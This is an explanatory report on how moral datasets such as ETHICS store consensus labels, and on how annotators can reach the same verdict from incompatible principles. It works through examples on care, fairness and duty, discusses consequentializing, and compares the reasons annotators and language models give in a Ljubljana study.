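# When annotators reach the same moral verdict for incompatible reasons

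## What it means to agree on a verdict but not on the reasons

A moral dataset is a collection of short descriptions of conduct, each stored with a judgment of whether the conduct was acceptable. Researchers use these datasets to check whether a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, gives the same moral judgments as people. Some also use them to train the model to do so. Several people normally judge each description, and when most of them give the same answer, researchers tend to store it as the consensus. Many datasets don't record why each person gave their answer, which matters because people who agree about one act may disagree about the next.

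### From a case to a stored label

Each description is a *case*, and the people who judge it are *annotators*. An annotator's judgment of a case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", is a *verdict*.

ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), follows the usual practice of keeping examples on which people agree about the verdict. For the part on everyday morality, crowd workers wrote pairs of first-person scenarios, each one or two sentences long, in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.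 They wanted clear-cut cases and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

Smaller projects often settle for a majority vote. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 items from ETHICS. They used the verdict that at least two annotators shared as the reference label, which they treat as a practical point of comparison and explicitly not as moral truth. A *consensus label* is a single verdict that stands for a case because all or most annotators gave it.

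The vote counts only verdicts, so the stored label does not change if an annotator keeps her verdict but completely changes her reason for it.

Some recent projects record annotators' reasons as well as their verdicts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, point out that earlier work on Reddit dilemmas typically reduced all the judgments on a post to the majority opinion or the most upvoted comment. Their own dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma, and each judgment pairs a binary verdict with the commenter's own explanation. In Kumar and Jurgens's (2025) *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, three annotators per scenario chose an action, explained the choice, and also rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted each of four ethical principles: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character.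 This took annotators so long that the researchers also ran a compact version, which asked only for the choice. The time needed to collect reasons is probably a large part of why they are missing from moral data.

Researchers then use the label to train a model. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large general collection. In *finetuning*, researchers continue the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples. The model takes a case and outputs a probability that the label is "wrong". The training procedure computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the stored label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. If the stored label is "wrong" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51; at 0.95 it would be about 0.05. After many thousands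 of adjustments, the model's answers follow the labels. RoBERTa-large, one of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues finetuned in this way, got 90.4% of the ordinary test cases on everyday morality right, and 63.4% of a harder set that the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues. Models of that generation are long obsolete, but they are still the simplest example of how a label is used in training. The penalty depends on the case, the model's output and the stored label, so the annotator's reason isn't used to compute it.

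### Four kinds of moral reason

A *rationale* is the reason an annotator states for a verdict. It may be a sentence in her own words or a box she ticks, and it may differ from what caused her to judge as she did. If she is at all consistent, her rationale states only part of a *principle*, a general rule that gives verdicts on many cases. What follows deals mainly with four families of reasons.

Consequentialist reasons appeal to an act's consequences because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, this view holds that moral rightness depends only on consequences. For the classic utilitarians, who counted pleasure and pain as the relevant consequences, breaking a promise is wrong because of how it affects people afterwards, not because someone promised.

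Deontological reasons appeal to a duty or rule. In the most familiar form of deontology that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes, a choice is right because it follows a moral norm, and some choices are forbidden no matter how much good they would do.

Care-based reasons appeal to the needs of particular people, especially the dependent and vulnerable, and to the relationships in which those needs arise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* says this view emerged as a distinct theory mostly through the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings.

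Fairness-based reasons concern what each person is due and whether people are treated consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the core requirement that cases alike in relevant respects be treated the same way.

Carse (1991) summarizes Gilligan's contrast between care and justice. The justice orientation treats the moral point of view as impartial, derives particular judgments from universal principles, and stresses formal equality. The care orientation does not treat impartiality as essential to morality, and making a good judgment is closer to perceiving what this person needs in this situation.

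These are families of theories, and the boundaries between them are not fixed. A consequentialist who counts false beliefs or violated rights as bad outcomes can condemn a lie that causes no pain, which sounds a lot like deontology. Care ethicists disagree about whether care is a practice, a virtue or a motive. Predicting a verdict therefore usually requires knowing the particular principle, not just the family it belongs to.

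### Mia's resit

*Case 1.* A school offers a resit to every pupil who failed an exam except Mia, who is going through a hard time. Two annotators judge this "wrong". The care annotator writes that the school hurt Mia when she most needed support, and the fairness annotator writes that the school treated pupils who had failed the same exam unequally. The stored label is "wrong", and measured agreement is perfect.

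In Case 2, the school offers a resit to Mia but to nobody else who failed. The care annotator now answers "permissible" because the school has responded to a pupil in trouble. The fairness annotator answers "wrong" and repeats her earlier rationale word for word.

The example has to specify each annotator's principle, because with looser principles the two annotators could agree about Case 2. "Relevantly alike" leaves open what is relevant, and need is a respectable criterion for sharing things out, alongside equality and desert. A fairness annotator who thinks that Mia's hard time sets her apart from the other pupils could accept Case 2. A care annotator could reject it because some of the others may be having a bad year too. The example therefore assumes that the fairness annotator thinks everyone who failed the exam has the same claim to a resit, whatever is going on at home. It also assumes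 that the care annotator thinks the school should help a pupil in Mia's position but does not owe the others a matching offer.

This gap also appears outside philosophy. *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments in which participants made an allocation decision that affected other people's welfare. The results supported the proposal that altruism arising from empathy can lead a person to violate a principle of justice. This is evidence about what people do when they feel compassion for someone in particular. It doesn't show that they hold care as a settled principle, but it suggests that real people face and make the choice in Case 2.

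The second pair of cases contrasts consequences with duty. In *Case 3*, a manager reads an employee's private messages and passes on what he finds, and the employee suffers for it. One annotator answers "wrong" because of the suffering, another because nobody may read private messages without permission. In *Case 4*, the manager reads the messages, finds nothing of interest and tells no one. The employee never learns of it and is no worse off. An annotator who counts only actual harm now has no objection, while the one who relies on the duty still objects. Critics of classical utilitarianism have long made the same point about lies and broken promises that cause no pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes replies that also apply here. A consequentialist can count the violation of a right as a bad outcome in itself, or she can judge acts by their likely effects, in which case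 the risk of discovery counts against the manager even though nothing came of it. An annotator who reasons in either way might therefore condemn Case 4.

| Case | First principle | Second principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone who failed except Mia gets a resit | Care: wrong | Fairness: wrong |
| 2. Only Mia gets a resit | Care: permissible | Fairness: wrong |
| 3. Manager reads private messages, employee suffers | Consequences: wrong | Duty: wrong |
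| 4. Manager reads private messages, no harm follows | Consequences: permissible | Duty: wrong |

Cases 1 and 3 are *congruent cases*, in which the principles under comparison give the same verdict. Cases 2 and 4 are *incongruent cases*, in which the principles give opposite verdicts.

### Incompatible reasons and merely different ones

Two annotators have *incompatible reasons* when the principles behind their rationales give opposite verdicts on at least one case in the intended range of use. Let a principle be a function *p* that assigns "wrong" or "permissible" to every case in that range, *R*. This is a simplification, since real people leave some cases undecided. Then *p*₁ and *p*₂ are incompatible over *R* if *p*₁(*x*) ≠ *p*₂(*x*) for some *x* in *R*. Agreement on a single case *x*₀ shows only that *p*₁(*x*₀) = *p*₂(*x*₀), so the principles may still give different verdicts elsewhere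 in *R*.

Under this definition, whether two annotators' reasons are compatible depends on the range of cases. A tool that only checks whether a school has left a pupil out of a general offer will never be used on Case 2, so for that tool the care annotator's and the fairness annotator's reasons are compatible. A chatbot that teachers consult about anything will eventually be asked about a case like it, so for the chatbot their reasons are incompatible. Without some limit on the range, almost any two people's reasons would count as incompatible, because almost any two people disagree about some imaginable act.

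Many reasons differ but are compatible. Suppose a man promised to drive a friend to a hospital appointment and didn't turn up. One annotator writes "it hurt her" and another writes "it broke a promise". One person can hold both reasons, because she may think the man did wrong in both ways. Machidon and colleagues built their annotation scheme on this kind of view. Their annotators could tick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and justice. The researchers adapted these from the tradition of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties and that a weightier duty can override any of them. They warn that different ticks don't necessarily mean bad annotation, because a harmful act may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust.

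The rationales in Case 1 also look compatible, since one person could believe both "it hurt Mia" and "it treated the pupils unequally". The conflict is between principles the two annotators left unstated. One holds that unequal treatment is no objection when it helps a pupil in need, and the other holds that need gives no pupil a better claim. Hardly anyone writes such principles in a one-line explanation, so a pair of rationales is only indirect evidence of incompatibility. The obvious way to test for it is to give both annotators Case 2.

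Two people can also share a list of principles and still reach different verdicts. If both object to harm and to broken promises but give them different weights, they will disagree about a promise that would do harm if kept.

Annotators also give the same label for different, though not necessarily incompatible, reasons in tasks unrelated to morality. In natural language inference, annotators say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) introduced the term *within-label variation* for cases where annotators choose the same label but explain it very differently, and found it in about 13% of a small dataset. Often the annotators had taken the sentence to answer different questions, so they disagreed about its meaning rather than about a rule. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared explanations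 that the same annotator gave when the evidence was a text and when it was an image, using items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted between the two. Of 850 pairs of explanations, 234 kept both the label and a similar rationale, and 157 kept the label while the rationale changed. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who share a type of reasoning are fairly likely to share a label, but that a shared label is a weaker guide to shared reasoning.

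None of these three studies used moral cases, and none tested whether the differing reasons would lead to opposite answers elsewhere. But they make it plausible that the same moral label can also hide different reasons, and an item from Machidon and colleagues is an example. A driver who is asked whether he isn't supposed to pay cash at the toll booth says he isn't, because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, but only two marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. We can't tell from the record whether the three would disagree about another excuse.

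A label like the "wrong" on Case 1 raises two questions. The first is whether it reflects a consensus. The annotators agreed on everything the researchers asked them, but they would disagree about Case 2, and people dispute which of those facts should count. The second question is what a model learns from the label. Care and fairness both fit "wrong" on Case 1 perfectly, so the label alone cannot teach a model which to follow when the school singles Mia out for help. More data of the same kind may not settle this either, because Case 2 splits the annotators and a dataset that keeps only cases with high agreement would probably have excluded it.

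## How conflicting principles produce one verdict

Two principles can conflict and still agree on most of the cases people think to ask about. How often they agree depends on how the cases are sampled. The *overlap* of two principles is the probability that they give the same verdict, *p*₁(*x*) = *p*₂(*x*), on a case *x* drawn from a distribution *D*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are again the principles written as functions from cases to verdicts.

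### A thousand cases

Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 questions about school decisions and works out the verdict on each under the two principles from Mia's example.

| | Fairness: wrong | Fairness: permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Care: wrong | 450 | 50 |
| Care: permissible | 50 | 450 |

The principles agree on 900 cases, an overlap of 90%, so only the other 100 distinguish them. Case 2, where only Mia gets a resit, is one of the 50 that are wrong on fairness only. The opposite case is a school that refuses everyone a resit, including Mia. It treats all the pupils alike but doesn't help the one in trouble.

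A small sample can miss the incongruent cases. Ten random cases include none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty include none about 4% of the time. A researcher who gave both annotators ten cases and got ten matching verdicts would learn little about whether their principles match.

The 90% overlap depends on the sampling as well as on the principles. If the researcher had sampled questions from schools that were deciding whether to make an exception for one pupil, perhaps half the questions would have been incongruent, and the overlap would have been 50% even though neither annotator had changed her mind. A single incongruent case within the intended range of use makes two principles incompatible, however high their overlap.

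### What agreement filtering removes

Suppose the researcher wants clean labels and drops every case on which the two annotators disagree. This removes all 100 incongruent cases. Care and fairness each predict every label in the remaining 900, and the overlap rises from 90% to 100%.

With a larger panel, the result depends on who is on it. Suppose five annotators judge each case, each consistently following one of the two principles, and the researcher keeps the case if at least four agree. All 900 congruent cases are kept. If the annotators come from an evenly divided pool, each incongruent case has a 37.5% chance of being kept, and its label depends on who happened to judge it. If 80% of the pool follows care, about 74 of the 100 incongruent cases are kept, nearly all with the verdict that care gives. The agreement threshold therefore removes only incongruent cases, but when most of the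 pool follows one principle, many of them remain, with labels that favour that principle.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ETHICS in much this way. Five crowd workers relabelled each example in the short everyday scenarios and in the parts on justice and deontology, and an example was kept if at least four agreed. For virtue ethics, three workers judged whether a character trait fitted a scenario, and all three had to agree. For utilitarianism, seven workers re-ranked each set of scenarios by pleasantness, and the set was kept if a majority agreed with every comparison between adjacent scenarios.

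The 95% rule for the long Reddit scenarios was stricter. If voters split 80 to 20 between two principles, an incongruent case would get 80% agreement, and the rule would remove it. The researchers counted votes by adding up the upvotes on comments that gave a clear judgment, so a popular comment counted far more than an obscure one.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contested Reddit scenarios in a separate, unlabelled set to test whether a model can detect disagreement. These posts had 40% to 60% of the votes on each side. They left posts with 60% to 95% agreement out of both this set and the labelled one, though those are the posts where one would expect to find a sizeable minority with a different principle. The test measured how often a model was less certain about a contested case than about a clear one, where guessing gives 50%. The best of three finetuned models scored 69%.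 All three date from 2018 or 2019, so we can't infer from this result how well current models would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues had good reasons to filter, since they wanted to test knowledge of widely shared judgments and annotators often disagree because somebody misread the text. When English-speaking annotators in India relabelled the short everyday test cases, their majority verdict matched the stored label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. But a filter based only on verdicts can't distinguish a misreading from a principled objection, so it removes both.

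Datasets built from ETHICS inherit its filter. *EALM* (2023), for example, recasts ETHICS as question-and-answer pairs and keeps the equivalent test sets. Russo and colleagues' Reddit collection instead stores individual judgments, including the dissenting ones.

### Complementary, opposed and matched reasons

Annotators who give the same verdict for different reasons need not disagree about anything else. A way of writing down moral theories that Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose helps to sort out the possibilities. They describe a theory by two things: which properties of the available options matter in a given situation, and how those properties weigh against one another. Let *K* be a situation, [*K*] the options open in it, and *N*(*x*, *K*) the set of properties of option *x* that matter there. Write *S* ⊵ *S*′ when the set of properties *S* weighs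 at least as much as *S*′. The permissible options are then

*R*(*K*) = {*x* ∈ [*K*] : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* ∈ [*K*]}.

An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. For a utilitarian, the only relevant property is the total welfare an option produces, and a total of 15 outweighs a total of 10. The report's function *p* carries the same information, because a case describes an option someone took in some situation, and *p* gives "permissible" when that option belongs to *R*(*K*).

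Two theories can agree about what matters but differ about how it matters. Dietrich and List give the example of two theories on which only rights violations count. One requires an agent to commit as few violations as possible, while the other permits only options with no violations. If every option violates somebody's rights but one involves fewer violations than the rest, the first theory permits that option and the second permits none. Two annotators who held these theories would tick the same "rights" box on every form.

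Two reasons are *complementary* when one theory can treat both as relevant, as with "it hurt her" and "it broke a promise" in the case of the missed hospital appointment. They are *opposed* when the theories they come from permit different options in at least one situation, as with the care and fairness principles in Mia's example. Opposed reasons are incompatible, as defined earlier, if that situation lies within the intended range of use. Two people who give complementary reasons can still hold opposed theories if they weigh the same properties differently.

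Reasons are *matched* when their theories permit the same options in every situation but contradict each other about why. Matched reasons are never incompatible under the report's definition, because there is no case in which they lead to different verdicts. Philosophers have a method for constructing them.

### Consequentializing

To *consequentialize* a theory is to build a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. According to Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), this is done by taking whatever the original theory uses to determine whether an act is permissible and using it to rank outcomes instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. In the counterpart, an outcome in which the agent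 breaks no commandment ranks above one in which he breaks any, and he must bring about an outcome that no available alternative outranks. Lying is wrong on both theories, but on the original it is wrong because God forbids it, and on the counterpart because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome.

The annotator who thinks nobody may read private messages without permission can also be given a consequentialist counterpart. If the counterpart ranks every outcome in which the manager reads the messages below every outcome in which he doesn't, it gives "wrong" on both Case 3 and Case 4. Building a counterpart is harder if breaking the rule once would prevent other people from breaking it twice. The Encyclopedia's example is Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't, yet two broken promises seem worse than one. Consequentializers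 usually reply that outcomes rank differently for different people, and that Abe, who has a special responsibility for his own promises, should prefer to keep his.

Portmore argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialized, or restated as a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some theories cannot be. One obstacle is a theory on which, in some situations, every available option is wrong. An ordinary ranking of a few options always puts at least one at the top, so the consequentialist version would have to permit something. Some philosophers avoid this problem with a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below another, but Brown rejects this solution.

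Dietrich and List give a more everyday example, taken from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a guest may take the medium or the small one, so those two must rank equally. Once the big piece has gone, the medium piece is the biggest left and only the small one is permissible, so the small piece must rank higher. No single ranking of the pieces can do both. Ranking relabelled options, such as "medium piece when a bigger one is available", would only restate the verdicts. In Dietrich and List's scheme, it is enough to treat being the biggest piece on offer as the relevant property and count it against an option.

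Philosophers also disagree about whether matched theories really differ, a dispute Schroeder describes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Jamie Dreier holds that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants. Suppose one person thinks equality helps to make an act right without making its outcome good, and another calls equality a good feature of outcomes. If equality plays the same role in both theories, Dreier thinks the two people would soon realize they had nothing to disagree about. Portmore replies that moral theories also explain what makes acts right, and that two theories can offer competing explanations of the same verdicts.

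Schroeder sides with those who see a real difference, at least for some theories. He considers Robert Nozick's example of a theory on which people should promote happiness but never use a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can offset another's loss, whereas the constraint divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to call only happiness "good" and isn't just choosing a different word. That seems a fair reply to Dreier. But if two theories match on every case, someone who has only an annotator's labels can't tell which theory the annotator holds, however many labels there are.

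### When matched reasons matter in practice

It makes no practical difference which theory produced a system's labels if the system only has to output "wrong" or "permissible" and its users only ask about cases where the two theories give the same verdict. This is probably true of much ordinary content screening. The choice of theory starts to matter when the system has to do more than this.

The clearest example is explanation. A chatbot that tells a manager not to read the messages may also have to explain why, and "she has a right to privacy" is a different answer from "this leads to a worse outcome for you to have brought about." As Schroeder says, a consequentialized theory can specify what people should do but can't straightforwardly explain why.

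A change of belief can also break the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that a perfectly good God wills whatever produces the most happiness. As long as he believes this, he gives the same verdicts as a utilitarian. If he became convinced that God wills cruelty, he would have to call cruelty right, and the utilitarian would not. Their agreement was therefore conditional on what he believed about God. (Agreement can also arise when people hold different factual beliefs whose effects cancel out.)

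Uncertainty is probably the most common reason that matched theories give different verdicts. Some philosophers consequentialize duties in order to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. A rule against reading private messages doesn't settle whether a manager may open a folder that has a 1% chance of containing some. One consequentialist counterpart of the rule gives reading them infinite disvalue, which is roughly how Schroeder says an absolute ban would translate. Another gives it a disvalue of 1,000. If no benefit is worth more than 100, both forbid the manager to read messages he knows to be private, so labels for cases in which all the facts are known can't distinguish them. But if opening the folder brings a benefit of 20, the first counterpart forbids it because even a 1% risk of infinite disvalue is too much, while the second permits it because the expected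 loss is only 10.

### Galileo and the Pope

Psychologists and computer scientists have made a similar distinction without reference to moral theory. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) separates *divergence*, a difference between two people's judgments of the same thing, from *misalignment*, a difference in how they represent it. If one person thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely, their divergence is 0.6. To measure misalignment, researchers commonly ask people how similar pairs of items are and compare their patterns of answers.

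The main example is Galileo, who held that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII, who held that the Earth is. Their models arranged the planets very differently but made nearly the same predictions about what an observer on Earth would see. Anyone who had asked both men only about things like the dates of eclipses would have concluded that they agreed. Some observations even seemed to support both models. For example, the stars look the same size all year. People who put the Earth at the centre said this was because the stars are always equally far away, while their opponents said the stars are so distant that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference. Observers could, however, tell the models apart by the phases of Venus.

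The constant size of the stars was a congruent case and Venus an incongruent one. Galileo and the Pope had opposed models, but it took an incongruent case to show it. Oktar and colleagues also note that some misalignment has no practical effect. Two people may experience red differently, but that needn't hinder communication if both find red closer to purple than to green.

Misalignment is broader than a conflict of principles, since it includes different beliefs about how the world works, but the method for measuring it might also work for moral cases. A fairness annotator would probably rate Case 1 and Case 2 as very similar, because in both the school treats Mia differently from everyone else who failed. A care annotator might rate them as opposites. These similarity ratings could reveal a difference that the matching verdicts on Case 1 hid, but they wouldn't be enough to show that the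 annotators would give opposite verdicts on Case 2.

### Testing for incompatible reasons

A practical test for incompatible reasons is to state each annotator's principle, look for a case where the principles give different verdicts, and check whether the intended use includes that case.

An annotator's stated reason has to be full enough for a researcher to work out a verdict on a case the annotator has not seen. "Everyone who failed the exam has the same claim to a resit, whatever is going on at home" is full enough, but "It was unfair" is too short. A researcher who has only a one-line rationale will have to ask the annotator for more, or guess the rest and check the guess.

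Dietrich and List's two questions suggest how to find a case on which the annotators might disagree. If one annotator thinks a property matters and the other doesn't, the researcher can change that property and hold the rest of the case fixed. Removing the employee's suffering from Case 3 gives Case 4. If both annotators think the same properties matter, the researcher can write a case in which those properties favor opposite verdicts. For example, a driver could keep his promise to take a friend to the hospital only by leaving his small child alone at home. Psychologists who study moral dilemmas also build congruent and incongruent versions of the same story. The researcher should then put the new case to both annotators, since people don't always judge as their stated principles require.

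A directed search like this should find a split much faster than random sampling, but random sampling is informative even when no split turns up. If 300 random cases from the intended use produce no disagreement, the true share of incongruent cases is probably below about 1%, because a share of 1% would yield at least one incongruent case in 300 about 95% of the time. This doesn't prove that the principles are compatible, and it doesn't apply to cases from a different use.

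The last step depends on what the system is for, and that can change. A model that only sorts employees' complaints about managers who read their messages will never receive Case 4, because the employee in that case never finds out. If the company later lets managers ask the same model for advice, a manager may well ask whether he can read an employee's messages as long as nobody finds out.

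## Recording annotators' reasons and measuring agreement on them

To test for incompatible reasons, researchers need a record of why each annotator gave a verdict. They can ask annotators to explain in their own words, tick reasons on a list, or rate how well each of several principles applies. The same two annotators can appear to agree about their reasons in one format and disagree in another.

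### Explanations in the annotator's own words

Free text suits Case 1 because neither annotator has to fit her reason into somebody else's categories. But many people write very little, or just repeat the case. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, tried to prevent this when they built LiveNLI, a dataset of explained judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. They required at least ten words, asked for new information about specific parts of the sentences, and told annotators not to call a statement ambiguous without giving its possible meanings. The explanations averaged about 29 words, compared with 13 in the older e-SNLI dataset. After about five explanations of the same label, further ones added little new vocabulary, so the researchers suggest collecting five when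 the budget is limited.

Jiang and colleagues also had annotators explain the labels they had chosen themselves. The e-SNLI annotators explained labels that others had already settled, so their explanations show how someone can justify a label, but not why anyone chose it.

Free text also leaves the researcher to decide which explanations give the same reason. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo and colleagues built from Reddit, commenters explain their verdicts in their own words. The researchers used a language model to identify the values in each explanation, which gave 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as the emotional well-being of somebody's brother. Software grouped similar expressions, and five people revised the groups until 60 values remained. Autonomy was the most common, with only 5.5% of all mentions, and the top ten made up 35.2%.

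These reasons look very varied partly because the list of values is so long. "Compassion" and "care" are separate values on it, so two commenters who wrote almost the same thing about a neglected sister could count as giving different reasons. Their reasons would look more alike with a list of ten values.

Russo and colleagues also measured how varied the values were on each dilemma, but they pooled everyone who commented. On a dilemma that split the commenters, this mixes the reasons of people who found the conduct acceptable with those of people who didn't. Someone could use the same data to study only commenters who agreed on the verdict. But Reddit commenters can read earlier replies before they write, so their reasons are less independent than those of separately recruited annotators.

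### Ticking boxes and highlighting words

A form that allows only one reason is the easiest to analyse but loses the most information. An annotator who thinks the school was both unkind and unfair to Mia has to pick one, so two annotators with the same view can pick different reasons and be recorded as disagreeing.

Letting annotators tick several boxes solves that problem but doesn't record how much each reason mattered to them. Two annotators may both tick "harm" and "justice" when harm was decisive for one and an afterthought for the other. The list can also suggest reasons to annotators, so someone who would never have mentioned respect may tick it because it is listed and seems to apply.

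Some projects also ask annotators to mark words in the text. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset of hate speech, annotators assigned moral categories such as harm or cheating to tweets and highlighted the words that expressed each one. On the Portuguese tweets, agreement on the categories was substantial or better by the usual standards. But a highlight shows only where an annotator found a reason, not what the reason was. Both annotators in Case 1 might highlight "except Mia", the care annotator because of who Mia is and the fairness annotator because of the word "except". The *MFTCXplain* guidelines also discouraged annotators from highlighting the same words for several categories, although "except Mia" could support both care and fairness.

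### Ratings of each principle

In Kumar and Jurgens's dataset, UniMoral, annotators scored the chosen action from 1 to 5 on each of the four principles and also rated influences on the decision, such as emotions, relationships and responsibilities. When a pilot showed almost no difference between the ratings for "legality" and "rules", the researchers merged the two.

Unlike checkboxes, ratings show degree, but they are easy to misread because they measure how well an action fits each principle, not which principle decided the verdict. For example, an annotator judging someone who returns a lost wallet can reasonably give high marks for following rules, respecting rights and acting with good character. Those marks show that all three principles support returning the wallet, but not which one the annotator would follow if they conflicted.

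People also use scales differently. If one annotator rates the four principles 5, 4, 5, 4 and another rates them 3, 2, 3, 2, they differ by two points on every principle. Subtracting each person's average makes the two sets of ratings identical. This correction is appropriate if the second annotator is just a cautious rater, but it removes a real disagreement if they think the action fits all four principles less well.

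Kumar and Jurgens report average ratings by language. For example, Russian speakers leaned more toward rules, and Spanish speakers toward the good of the majority. These averages don't show whether two people who chose the same action did so for different reasons, but the individual records could, since three annotators answered the full set of questions on each of 194 dilemmas in each of six languages.

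### Measuring agreement on reasons

When annotators can tick several boxes, researchers commonly use *Jaccard overlap*, the number of reasons that two people share divided by the number that at least one of them ticked:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one annotator ticks harm and promise-keeping and another ticks harm and truthfulness, they share one of three reasons, an overlap of 0.33. The overlap is also 0.33 if the first ticks only harm and the second ticks harm, respect and justice, but in that case the second annotator may simply be more thorough.

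For forms that allow one reason, the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each category, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

To find out whether annotators share reasons as well as verdicts, a researcher should compute kappa on their reasons, using only the items where their verdicts match. Suppose two annotators judge 100 items and give the same verdict on 80. They also give the same reason on 48 of those 80, so observed agreement on reasons is 0.6. If there are two possible reasons and both annotators use each half the time, chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which means their reasons match only slightly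 more often than they would by chance.

The 80% figure must also be corrected for chance before it can be compared with the 0.2. If both annotators judge half the items morally wrong, chance agreement on verdicts is also 0.5, and the kappa for verdicts is 0.6. That is three times the 0.2, rather than the four times suggested by the uncorrected figure.

Kappa can mislead when a reason is rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators tagged the kinds of reasoning that each item required. They agreed on whether one tag applied 98.99% of the time, but kappa was nearly zero. Two people who almost never use a tag will agree on nearly every item by chance. If each uses it once in 100 items, and on different items, they agree on 98 and kappa is just below zero. A list of moral principles is likely to include a few rarely used ones, such as gratitude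 or self-improvement, so it helps to report raw agreement alongside kappa.

### The Ljubljana study

The most direct evidence on moral cases comes from Machidon and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana. They chose 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS and kept those that seemed to depend on a moral consideration, because many of the original items can be solved from superficial clues. Three people annotated each item, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background, so the figures come from a small and fairly similar group.

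The annotators agreed on verdicts 88.1% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.755. They agreed less on their reasons, which were recorded differently across the dataset. For everyday morality, annotators who answered "morally wrong" ticked principles from the list of ten. For deontology, where each item is a request followed by an excuse, they picked one main ground for their verdict on the excuse and could add principles from the same list if the case had a moral side. For justice, they picked one ground, usually "deserved" or "not deserved". For utilitarianism and virtue, they wrote free text, which the researchers have left for later work.

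The researchers also gave the items to seven language models. Three of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, were leading commercial models at the time and matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items.

| Reasons compared | Annotators with each other | Commercial models with each other | Annotators with all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, principles (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
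| Deontology, principles (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Deontology, main ground (share of pairs matching) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice, ground (share of pairs matching) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can agree with people on verdicts while giving different grounds. The table supports this, but it also shows that annotators differed from one another nearly as much. On deontology principles, where the researchers see the strongest divergence, annotators overlapped with models at 0.235 and with other annotators at only 0.265. The pattern of choices is stronger evidence that models differ from people. The main ground annotators picked most often for deontology items was that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty, with 37.9% of choices, whereas the commercial models picked "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

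In the toll booth item, all seven models and all three annotators rejected the driver's excuse that he had stolen the car. Every model marked the excuse as morally wrong, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant. The researchers think the models reacted to the theft, while most of the annotators asked whether a theft has any bearing on paying the toll. All three pairs of annotators agreed on the verdict, but only one pair gave the same reason.

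It is less clear how well the overlap figures measure agreement on the reasons behind matching verdicts, because Machidon and colleagues don't say that they restricted the calculation to items where the verdicts matched. For everyday morality, only annotators who answered "morally wrong" ticked any principles, so two who both ticked something must have given the same verdict. But if the researchers counted an annotator who answered "not morally wrong" as having ticked nothing, every split verdict added an overlap of zero and lowered the average. If a fifth of the pairs were split, the overlap among the rest would be a little over 0.5. For deontology, two annotators could both tick principles even if one accepted an excuse as morally right and the other rejected it as morally wrong, so 0.265 isn't a measure of agreement among people who shared a verdict.

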